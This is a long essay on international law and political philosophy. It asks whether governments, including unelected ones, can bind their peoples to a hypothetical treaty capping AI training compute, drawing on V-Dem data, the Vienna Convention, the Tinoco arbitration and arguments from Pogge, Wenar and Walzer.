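# State consent and popular authorization for international limits on AI development

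## What an international AI authority would restrict, and who would have to agree

Governments would found an international AI authority by treaty and give it the power to limit which AI systems anyone may build. No such body exists yet. Its proponents often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in its member states. Like the IAEA, an AI authority would normally depend on the agreement of governments. When a government signed the treaty, its state would be bound, and everyone living there would be subject to the authority's limits.

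Few people object to most treaties, such as agreements on postal rates, because they lose little by them. An international AI authority would forbid certain work to firms and researchers in every member state. Its decisions would also affect many other people, both those the forbidden systems might have harmed and those they might have cured or made richer. National regulators forbid things too, but where elections are free, voters who dislike a ban can replace the government behind it. Voters would have less influence over an international council, because one country's election changes only one seat, and people in countries without free elections would have no vote to use against a ban. The problem of authorization is whether the agreement of governments gives the authority a right to forbid this work and, if it does not, what could.

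### The model treaty

It helps to have one text on which to test the arguments. The model treaty is invented. It has four parts:

1. Nobody in a member state may train an AI model with more than a set amount of training compute. (Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while producing a model from data, usually stated in floating-point operations, or FLOP.)
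2. A developer who wants to go above the cap needs a licence, which the authority grants only on evidence that the training run is safe.
3. The authority's inspectors may enter large data centres and check how the owners use their chips.
4. A council of member governments decides on sanctions. It can stop the sale of advanced chips to a member that breaks the rules, and to a state outside the treaty that lets firms train above the cap. The council can also move the cap by vote.

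Each member has to enact the first three parts as domestic law, so firms are subject to an ordinary statute with ordinary penalties.

Researchers and campaigners have already worked out most of these parts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described national rules that would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs and could eventually require regulators to approve each run beforehand. Usage reports and inspections of data centres would catch undeclared runs. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regimes, and a separate agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, also supported licensing, calling on every country to license AI systems both before development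 and before release.

Belfield counts compute instead of measuring danger directly because developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. The usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 was 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, and Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. The rules could therefore concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. But a fixed cap would soon be outdated, because more developers can reach it as chips improve, and better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less compute. (Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains would weaken the case for the whole scheme.) The council therefore has to be able to change the cap, which means that a state that joins is agreeing to a procedure whose results it cannot foresee.

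### The chain of authority

An international AI authority would derive its power over firms from citizens, through their governments and states. Suppose it refuses a licence to a firm in Toronto. It may do so because Canada is a party to the treaty that created it. Canada is a party because its government ratified the treaty, confirming that the state is bound. The government could speak for Canadians because they elected it and can vote it out.

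There are four places where this can fail.

A government that agrees to limit AI development may not represent its people. If an AI firm is based in a country whose people cannot vote out their rulers, the government's consent does not show that the people consent too. The government controls them, but they may never have given it permission to sign on their behalf.

A state may agree to join under pressure. Belfield presents access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining. A country that makes no such chips but needs them for its banks and hospitals may have little real choice, and it is hard to say when such an offer becomes a threat.

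Other member states may outvote a state after it joins. For example, Canada might accept a cap on AI development at one level, and the authority's council might later lower the cap despite Canada's vote against the change. A Toronto firm would then have to follow a limit that its own government opposed.

The cap could also affect firms in a state that never agreed to it, because the model treaty's council can cut off chips to states outside the treaty.

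### Consent, authorization and legitimacy

State consent is a government's formal agreement, on behalf of its state, to be bound by an international rule. Popular authorization means that the people a commitment will govern have approved it, either directly or through representatives they chose and can remove. An elected government's signature may provide both, so the two are easy to confuse, but a military ruler's signature provides only state consent. Popular authorization can also exist without state consent, as when a population votes for a treaty in a referendum and its government then declines to ratify it. Some reformers would go beyond national approval and put limits on AI development to a global citizens' assembly.

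Legitimacy is an institution's moral right to make rules. But lawyers often use the word to mean that a body is lawful, in that its member states ratified the treaty by the correct procedure and its council stayed within its powers. Survey researchers use it to mean that people accept the body.

An authority can easily be legitimate in one of these three senses but not the others. Suppose a junta ratifies the model treaty with every document in order, state television praises it for a year, and 80% of the population then tell a pollster that they approve. The treaty is lawful and popular there, but neither fact settles whether the authority has the right to stop a researcher in that country from training a model. An authority could also have that right and be widely disliked. "Legality" is a better name for the lawyer's sense and "trust" for the pollster's, which leaves "legitimacy" for the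 moral sense.

### How many people can remove their government

How much the first failure matters depends on how common it is. The most detailed count comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough fairness or freedom of expression and association for a real contest. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. The table gives the report's figures for the end of 2025, with shares of countries calculated from its counts.

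| Type of government | Countries | Share of countries | People | Share of people | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 17% | 0.6 billion | 7% | Norway, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 31% | 1.6 billion | 19% | United States, South Africa |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 32% | 3.8 billion | 46% | India, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 20% | 2.3 billion | 28% | China, United Arab Emirates |

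The world's countries divide about evenly, with 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but 74% of people live in autocracies. The even split is less certain than the population share, because Nord and colleagues put 21 countries so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, or 47% to 59% of the total. Their count also includes a few units, such as Hong Kong and Zanzibar, that could not join the model treaty as states.

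The 74% figure depends heavily on classifying India as an autocracy. India has roughly 1.45 billion people, nearly a quarter of everyone counted as living under autocracy, and V-Dem does not treat it as a borderline case. But V-Dem's standard covers the freedom of the press and of civil society as well as whether voters can remove a government. Someone who thinks Indian voters can still remove theirs would put the share nearer 56%, which is still a majority.

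If every state ratified the model treaty, the authority would have the consent of every government and, through elected representatives, the authorization of about a quarter of humanity. Restricting membership to democracies would exclude unrepresentative governments but leave the other three quarters in states that never agreed. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for votes there, because many of these states control most of what their people hear. Nord and colleagues found that government censorship of the media worsened substantially in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025.

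### What governments have agreed to so far

No international agreement yet stops anyone from training a model. There has been plenty of activity, most of it in the second half of 2026, but very little of it is binding.

The widest participation is at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states can discuss it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can impose rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review them and perhaps give them "more teeth" comes in 2027 or 2028.

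A smaller group of leaders, brought together by Finland and Norway, called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution", in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The document does not use the word "binding", and a promise to explore something obliges nobody, including the signatories, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a call for binding government oversight. The first list of signatures covers 20 states and the European Commission. V-Dem classifies 15 of those states as democracies and five as autocracies (Bahrain, Kazakhstan,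 Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates).

Singapore went further five days later. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and institutions first and usually leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the UN did with climate change. Because it would bind the states that ratified it, the convention is the closest of these initiatives to the model treaty. So far it is only a suggestion in a speech, and Balakrishnan did not ask for a cap either. He thought it was too late to call for a halt. Garekar reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework. V-Dem's table classes both Singapore and Türkiye as electoral autocracies, so the question of whom a government speaks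 for already applies to the states asking for a treaty.

The most specific commitments are in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better reporting of incidents, and the developers promised mechanisms to shut down their own models. The Dutch government files the document as a diplomatic statement, and it contains no procedure for ratification or sanctions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside heads of government. Because these companies agreed to limit themselves, their commitments don't depend on anyone else having the right to limit them. But the companies can change their minds, and the declaration doesn't cover those that didn't sign, including Google and Meta.

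All this fits Chesterman's judgement in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that international responses to AI are "overwhelmingly non-binding". At least one treaty exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but it does not limit training. Participation is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. The 163 delegations in Geneva suggest that attendance has improved since then. But most of those governments host no leading developer, and Chesterman points out that private firms in a few jurisdictions make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it.

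The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris Declaration. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the purpose of the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, these are undertakings to talk and a shared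 principle about military use, and none of them would limit what a company may train.

The American government has also said that it does not want an international AI authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The model treaty could hardly work without both countries. The American refusal comes from an elected government, since V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, although it lost the rank of liberal democracy in 2025. Chinese citizens cannot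 vote out the government that is asking for coordination.

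## How a government commits its state in law, whether or not it was elected

If China and Canada both ratified the model treaty, their ratifications would be equally valid under international law, even though Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. The main rules on how states make and end treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Its preamble describes treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. This matters less because much of the text restates customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the Convention as codifying custom that was already binding.

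### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless they choose a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state, so even one that voted for the text can stay out.

The next step is signature, for which a diplomat normally needs "full powers", a document from the state's competent authority naming the person who may act for the state. Article 7 exempts heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, who can perform every act of treaty-making because of their office, however they came to hold that office. If a person without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

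A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for that, but important treaties usually also require ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A government that signed the model treaty and a week later encouraged a firm to start an enormous training run would probably violate this duty. A government typically ratifies by depositing a document with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Domestic law determines whether parliament must approve first.

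The treaty enters into force once the conditions it sets are met. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required ratification by 44 named states, and it has never taken effect because several of them held out. The model treaty could name the United States and China in the same way, but either could then stop it from taking effect. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. This can be a serious commitment. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, yet in 2014 an arbitral tribunal relied on provisional application to award about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

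Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse. If Canada ratified the model treaty and its parliament then refused to enact the licensing rules, Canada would be in breach.

### Effective control and the Tinoco arbitration

The Vienna Convention contains no test for who counts as head of state after a coup. Lawyers have traditionally used a test of effective control, under which whoever actually governs the country and has some prospect of staying in power speaks for the state. The best-known statement of the test is the arbitral award in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), which lawyers call the Tinoco case.

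In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. He governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe, and his government fell the next month. The restored government passed a Law of Nullities in 1920 that cancelled his contracts and some of his currency. The law hurt two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in cancelled notes, and an oil company held a concession to explore four of the country's eight provinces. Britain took up both claims, and the two countries chose William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator.

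Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government could not bind the country because it violated the constitution of 1871. Taft replied that every revolution violates the constitution it overturns, so by this argument no revolution could create a government. He instead asked whether everyone within Tinoco's reach recognized his control and whether any rival was acting as a government. For two years the courts had sat, Congress had legislated and nobody had seriously contested Tinoco's rule. Taft concluded that Tinoco's government had been an actual sovereign government.

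Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognize Tinoco's government. Twenty other states had recognized it. Taft accepted that non-recognition can be evidence that a government lacks control. But the United States had refused because Tinoco took power illegally, and a refusal on that ground was weak evidence about whether he governed. Britain's refusal didn't prevent it from bringing the claims.

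The award refers several times to the "acquiescence" of the people, a much weaker requirement than popular consent. Costa Rica argued that nobody could have removed Tinoco by ballot or unarmed opposition, and that armed opposition could not be organized inside the country. Taft answered that the causes of Tinoco's undisturbed rule were unimportant, so even a population too frightened to resist would count as acquiescing.

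Britain nevertheless lost most of what it wanted. As the regime collapsed, the bank had paid out $200,000 that it knew was for the personal use of Tinoco and his brother, and Taft refused to hold the state liable for it. He did give the bank a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained from the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because only one chamber of Tinoco's congress had approved its tax exemptions, and his own constitution required both chambers to approve them in joint session. So a usurper can bind the state, but only when acting for the state and within the law the usurper has left in place.

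Neither claim involved a treaty. But Taft quoted with approval a textbook by the jurist Edwin Borchard, who wrote that treaties made by a government in full control are generally valid obligations of the state, and that the government's constitutional legitimacy doesn't affect whether it represents the state abroad.

### Why obligations outlast governments

The party to a treaty is the state, which continues when its government changes, so the treaty still binds it. The practical reason for this rule is that countries need to be able to rely on each other's promises. Suppose a country closes its largest training clusters because its rival has promised to do the same. If a coup or an election in the rival country cancelled that promise, the first country would have given up valuable clusters for very little, and few governments would make such bargains.

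Hungary tested the principle in the 1990s. Its communist government had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1992, Hungary's first freely elected government after communism tried to terminate the agreement. Hungary argued, among other things, that the political changes since 1977 were a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997, holding that the old political conditions had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent.

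The rule also binds dictators to the promises of elected governments. The parliamentary government of Burma, now Myanmar, ratified the Genocide Convention in 1956, six years before the army took over. According to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), the International Court of Justice found on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had breached the convention through its military's operations against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017. The convention still bound the state after 70 years and several changes of regime.

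### When consent is void

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state can challenge its consent only on grounds the Convention provides, and these do not include having had an unelected government at the time.

The nearest is Article 46, which covers consent given in violation of domestic rules on who may conclude treaties. The violation must concern a rule of fundamental importance, and it must be manifest, meaning objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. This test is hard to meet. In 1975 Nigeria's military ruler, Yakubu Gowon, signed a declaration with Cameroon on their maritime boundary. A later Nigerian government argued that the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council had never approved it, as the constitution required. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002, holding that limits on a head of state's authority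 are not manifest unless they are at least properly publicized, and that states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional arrangements. A state can also lose the right to invoke Article 46 by behaving as though the treaty were valid, so a restored democracy that keeps complying for a few years may no longer be able to challenge the treaty on this ground.

Error and fraud can also invalidate a state's consent. Corruption can too, but only if another negotiating state was directly or indirectly responsible for the bribe. Article 50 would not apply if a chip company, acting on its own, bribed a president to join the model treaty.

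The Convention covers two forms of coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening its representative personally. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. International law had long upheld treaties that victors imposed by force. In January 1966, a member of the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, argued that the old rule on treaties concluded "at pistol point" was no longer acceptable, according to the meeting record (United Nations, 1966).

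Many newly independent states thought the change did not go far enough. They had more reason to fear a cut in aid or trade than an invasion. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which went to the General Assembly, had a rule on force but none on economic or political pressure. In the United Nations legal committee, one delegation regretted that the draft did not make clear that such pressure was also coercion. A sub-committee of what is now the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization considered adding the words "or by economic or political pressure"; most of its members were in favour, but the Japanese member preferred the original. Nineteen states, mostly African and Asian, proposed a similar amendment at the Vienna conference. Opponents feared that almost any unequal bargain would become open to challenge, and the sponsors withdrew the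 amendment in exchange for a declaration, separate from the treaty, condemning economic coercion.

Most lawyers therefore read "force" in Article 52 as armed force. If a member of the model treaty threatened to bomb a neighbour's data centres unless it joined, the neighbour's consent would be void, but it would stand if the member threatened only to cut off the neighbour's supply of advanced chips. The opponents' concern about unequal bargains was reasonable, since nearly every trade agreement involves some pressure of this kind. But this narrow reading leaves states that depend on imported chips with almost no legal protection against such a threat.

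### Disputed seats at the United Nations

Effective control is a less clear test when two groups claim to be the government. The question arises at the UN each year because every delegation to the General Assembly needs credentials from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A nine-member Credentials Committee examines the credentials, and the Assembly makes the final decision on who takes the state's seat. These decisions have not always matched who controlled the territory. The government in Taipei kept China's seat until 1971, 22 years after it lost the mainland.

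In 1974, South Africa's government controlled its territory and faced no rival government, but it denied the vote to the black majority. The UN General Assembly rejected its delegation's credentials, as it had in earlier years, although the UN's legal counsel had advised in 1970 that the Assembly could not use credentials to suspend a member's rights. After France, Britain and the United States vetoed the country's expulsion in the Security Council, the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the rejection barred the delegation from taking part. The Assembly upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, and South Africa did not take part again until 1994. The case is the strongest precedent for treating an unrepresentative government as unable to speak for its people. But the Assembly has not applied it to autocracies generally, and South Africa remained a UN member and a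 party to its treaties throughout.

The UN has avoided deciding who represents Myanmar since the coup of February 2021. The ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the Assembly and kept his seat. In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status and said he had been dismissed from the civil service in February 2021 (AsiaOne, *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy Kyaw*, 2026). The government wants to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. After the Assembly's session of 2 December, DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported that the Credentials Committee, whose members this year include the United States, China and Russia, had again deferred the question and that Kyaw Moe Tun had stayed on as the incumbent.

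The deferral left both sides' claims to represent Myanmar undecided, so Burma Campaign UK read too much into it when it welcomed the decision as a victory for Myanmar's peoples and a public rejection of the military leader's attempts to gain international legitimacy. Other parts of the UN system have dealt with the military. At hearings in the genocide case in 2022, the International Court of Justice let the junta's representatives appear for Myanmar while the ambassador of the junta's opponents sat at the UN in New York.

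The Taliban have controlled Afghanistan since August 2021, but they don't hold its UN seat either. Diplomats from the fallen republic still staff the mission in New York, led by Nasir Ahmad Faiq. Faiq did not address the General Assembly's annual debate in September, the sixth year running without an Afghan speech (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*). On 28 November, Ariana News' *Tahawol* (2026) described the seat as still deadlocked. A week later, the mission was calling for an inclusive political process in Afghanistan (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan's UN Mission Calls for Inclusive Political Process*). The mission cannot carry out a treaty there because it does not govern the country.

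### Franck's right to democratic governance

In 1992 the American international lawyer Thomas Franck argued in "The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance" that the law was moving away from effective control. He thought democracy was becoming a global entitlement, and that governments would increasingly need to meet international standards for others to accept them as legitimate. He based this on existing rights to self-determination, free expression and participation in elections. Recent events also supported his argument. More than 110 governments had committed themselves to multiparty elections, the UN had started to monitor some of those elections, and governments across the Americas had condemned the 1991 coup against Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide.

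For some years practice seemed to support him. The Security Council authorized force to restore Aristide in 1994, and African governments later agreed to suspend from their regional organization any regime that took power unconstitutionally. An earlier rule of this kind had little effect. In 1907 the Central American republics promised not to recognize governments that came to power by coup until free elections had taken place, but Taft ruled in the Tinoco award that their agreement could not change general international law.

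Later practice did not support Franck's thesis. The African Union suspended Egypt after the 2013 coup, but readmitted it the next year under the general who had led the coup. Other governments continued to deal with Thailand's military rulers after the 2014 coup. By 2011 the international lawyer Jean d'Aspremont was already writing of the "rise and fall" of democracy in international law. The cases that did support Franck were narrower than his thesis, since they mostly concerned recent coups against elected leaders. States continued to make treaties with long-established autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia, and an AI treaty would need the consent of such governments.

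### An unelected government signs the model treaty

Suppose a general overthrows an elected government, dissolves parliament and rules for a year without a serious rival. The general then signs and ratifies the model treaty, mainly to secure a supply of chips. The general has also replaced the old constitution, which required parliament to approve treaties.

The ratification is valid because the general is head of state under Article 7 and has effective control. Article 46 offers little basis for challenging it, because on Taft's reasoning the relevant domestic law is the law in force at the time, which the general wrote. The pressure over chips was economic, so it falls outside Article 52. The state must now enact the cap, admit inspectors and punish firms that train without a licence. It also gets a seat on the council, where the general's delegate can vote on the cap that applies in Toronto.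 The result would be less certain if the elected government still held part of the country and sent in its own ratification, because the depositary would have to decide which one to accept.

If voters later bring back an elected government, the treaty binds it too. The new government could argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and the model treaty already provides for changes in AI by letting the council move the cap. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Articles 54 and 56, the government could therefore leave only if every other party agreed, or if it gave at least twelve months' notice and showed that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied it. There are strong moral objections to holding a people to a promise it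 had no part in making, but they would not be a defence if the new government let a firm train above the cap.

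## Whether an unrepresentative government's consent can bind its people

Under international law, a general who seizes power can ratify the model treaty and bind the state. Whether the people living under the general then have a moral duty to respect the treaty is a separate question. An argument that they do might run as follows:

1. Anyone who consents to a rule has a duty to follow it.
2. When a government ratifies a treaty, it gives consent for its people.
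3. Therefore, when a government ratifies a treaty, its people have a duty to follow it.

Premise 1 holds for most ordinary promises, except those made under threat or by mistake. Premise 2 is much harder to defend. A lawyer can settle a case on a client's behalf only because the client hired the lawyer. Effective control, the legal test for who speaks for a state, doesn't require that the people chose their government in any comparable way. The argument therefore needs some other account of what makes a government its people's representative.

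### What could make a government a representative

Election is the most obvious thing that could make premise 2 true. Voters choose a government knowing that it will make decisions of this kind, and people who voted for the losing side had an equal say and can try again. This justification is imperfect, because few people base their vote on a treaty, and children and later generations don't vote at all. If premise 2 depends on election, it is false for the governments of about three quarters of humanity, by V-Dem's count.

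Acquiescence is a weaker requirement. In the Tinoco case, Taft accepted it even from people too frightened to resist. But silence is evidence of agreement only if people could have objected safely. David Hume explained why in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), using the example of a poor man who stays in his country because he speaks no other language and cannot afford to leave. Hume thought that saying this man consents to its government is like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

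Effective rule supports premise 2 even less. It shows that a government can carry out its promises, which foreign governments need to know. Police negotiate with a hostage-taker because he can also carry out his promises, but nobody thinks the hostages owe anything under the deal.

The last possible basis for binding consent is that the ruler serves the people's interests. A parent can consent to a child's operation although the child never appointed the parent, and perhaps a ruler who governs well can consent to a treaty in the same way. But parents decide for children because children cannot yet decide for themselves, whereas adults in an autocracy could form a view about AI if their government let them discuss it. This account also makes the ruler's consent redundant. The cap's protection against dangerous AI may be a good argument for the treaty, but it would give people the same reason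 to respect the cap if their ruler had refused to sign.

### Pogge on the privileges of any ruler

In *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Pogge described four privileges that governments have internationally: to borrow, to make treaties, to import arms and to sell natural resources. In "Severe Poverty as a Human Rights Violation" (2007), he noted that a group gets these privileges by controlling most of the means of coercion in a country, however it came to power and however it rules. Its treaties bind the country's future population as well as the present one. Pogge has argued that rich countries give dictators these privileges and then treat the results as the free choices of poor countries.

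Pogge was responding to the argument that the rules of world trade are justified because poor countries chose to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). Nigeria joined on 1 January 1995 under the military dictator Sani Abacha, as did Myanmar under a junta and Indonesia under Suharto. Zaire joined two years later under Mobutu Sese Seko. These rulers presumably had good reasons of their own for joining, but ruling a population by force did not give them the right to consent for it. In Pogge's view, even a fairly chosen government could not have consented for everyone. More than half of the 18 million people who died each year from poverty-related causes were children under five, and nobody was entitled to accept those deaths on their behalf.

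The privileges also affect who ends up in power. Someone who overthrows a government can sell the country's oil, and courts all over the world will treat the buyer as the owner, whereas someone who buys goods from a warehouse robber doesn't come to own them. When Pogge was writing, Nigeria exported about two million barrels a day, worth $50–100 million, so anyone who seized power there could pay the soldiers needed to keep it. Military rulers had governed the country for 28 of the previous 36 years.

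The model treaty would add to this prize, because whoever controls a member state gets its council seat and its access to advanced chips. The added incentive to stage a coup is probably small, since a council seat is worth far less to a junta than an oil field. But Pogge's objection to premise 2 doesn't depend on incentives, and it applies to the model treaty as much as to the WTO.

### Wenar on stolen resources

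Another philosopher, Leif Wenar, reached a similar conclusion from the law of property. In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008), Wenar argued that many resource-rich countries are full of very poor people because the resources are being stolen. The two main United Nations human rights covenants say that all peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth, from which Wenar inferred that a country's oil belongs to its people. On this view, a ruler who sells the oil without their authorization is selling stolen goods, and drivers in rich countries are buying them. Replying to critics in Cato Unbound's *Living Up to Our Principles* (2008), Wenar insisted that the case rests entirely on property rights.

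Wenar argued that people can authorize a sale without voting on it if they can find out about it, can protest without risking severe punishment, and let it go ahead. To identify regimes that clearly fail this test, he suggested using the country ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties. The test fixes a flaw in the idea of acquiescence by specifying when silence counts as authorization. It is also easier to pass than a test of free elections, and some electoral autocracies would probably pass it.

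Wenar's argument is hard to apply to AI because the model treaty doesn't sell anything. A people owns its oil, but it is odd to say that a people owns the option of training a very large model. In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, a reply to Wenar, Wisor argued that reformers of the resource trade should concentrate on reducing harm instead of enforcing property rights. That approach applies more easily to treaties because it focuses on whether a ruler's signature leaves people worse off, which Wenar's argument treats as secondary.

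### Odious debt

Lawyers have debated a similar question about loans. Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist in exile, argued in 1927 that a new government need not repay an "odious" debt. A debt is odious if the old regime borrowed without the people's consent and for purposes that did not benefit them, and the lender knew this. After the war of 1898, the United States refused to let Spain pass on to Cuba debts that Spain had run up partly to suppress Cuban revolts. Taft used similar reasoning when he refused to make Costa Rica repay money that the bank knew was for Tinoco's personal use.

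International courts have never clearly adopted the doctrine, and most new governments pay inherited debts because they want to borrow again. South Africa's first democratic government took on the debts of the apartheid state. The economists Michael Kremer and Seema Jayachandran later suggested that an international body should declare a regime odious in advance, so that banks would know its successors could refuse to repay loans made after that.

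A restored democracy that used Sack's three conditions to get out of the model treaty could easily show that the people had not consented. It could also show that the other members knew this, since anyone can look up how V-Dem classifies a government. The case would therefore depend on whether the treaty benefited the people. The treaty would look odious if the general had joined in return for personal payments, but not if the cap had kept the population safer.

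### Self-determination and reliance

*The Moral Standing of States* (Walzer 1980) gives the best-known reason for accepting unelected governments as they are. Michael Walzer wrote it in reply to four critics who thought that his earlier book on just war gave tyrannical states too much protection. He argued that foreigners should presume that even an undemocratic government fits the community it rules, because they know little about that community and its members have a right to work out their own political arrangements. The presumption fails in extreme cases, such as massacre or enslavement. Walzer imagined that Sweden had a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. He thought Sweden should not use it, even if Algerians would be better governed and feel no loss.

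David Luban, one of Walzer's critics, answered that a government may fit its people only as a boot fits a face it has been standing on. His point about the word "fit" is fair, but Walzer can concede it and still hold that outsiders are bad at judging whether a people accepts its government.

The bigger problem is that Walzer was writing about what foreigners may do, and he thought citizens remain free to reject their government and even overthrow it. The presumption may give Canada a reason to accept the general's signature instead of looking for someone else to sign, but it gives the general's subjects no reason to think they promised anything. If a community has a right to work out its own arrangements, it should be able to reconsider a treaty after the general has gone, but the model treaty has no withdrawal clause.

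A different reply appeals to reliance, the practical reason why treaties outlast governments. People in other countries who gave something up because of the general's promise are as innocent as the general's subjects. Under ordinary agency law, a company can be liable for a deal that its employee had no authority to make, if the company gave outsiders the impression that the employee had that authority. But the company is liable because of its own conduct, and people who live under a dictator have done nothing to create such an impression. The other government also knew whom it was dealing with, as a bank does when it lends to a dictator.

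The comparison with a bank is imperfect, however, because a bank can lend its money to somebody else, while a country worried about AI training in an autocracy can only negotiate with the government that controls the data centres. Reliance therefore gives a restored democracy a weaker duty than the one in the argument's conclusion. The duty is to be considerate, for example by giving long notice before leaving the agreement and not starting a secret training run in the meantime.

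### Burdens on a people and limits on its rulers

Some treaties mostly limit what rulers may do. When a dictator joins a treaty against torture, the people give up nothing, because the dictator never had a right to torture them. It would be strange for a later government to call the treaty invalid because the people never consented to it. Consent matters much more for a loan, because the ruler spends the money and the people repay it.

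The cap on AI training has features of both. It applies to everyone in a member state, including the government, so it would stop a ruler from training an enormous model for surveillance or weapons. It would also reduce the risk that a badly designed system harms the population. But it forbids work that private researchers want to do, and it may delay medicines and economic growth that ordinary people would have welcomed. If the negotiators exempted state laboratories, the balance would shift sharply in the ruler's favor, because the ruler would have a monopoly on the most powerful models and a treaty to justify it.

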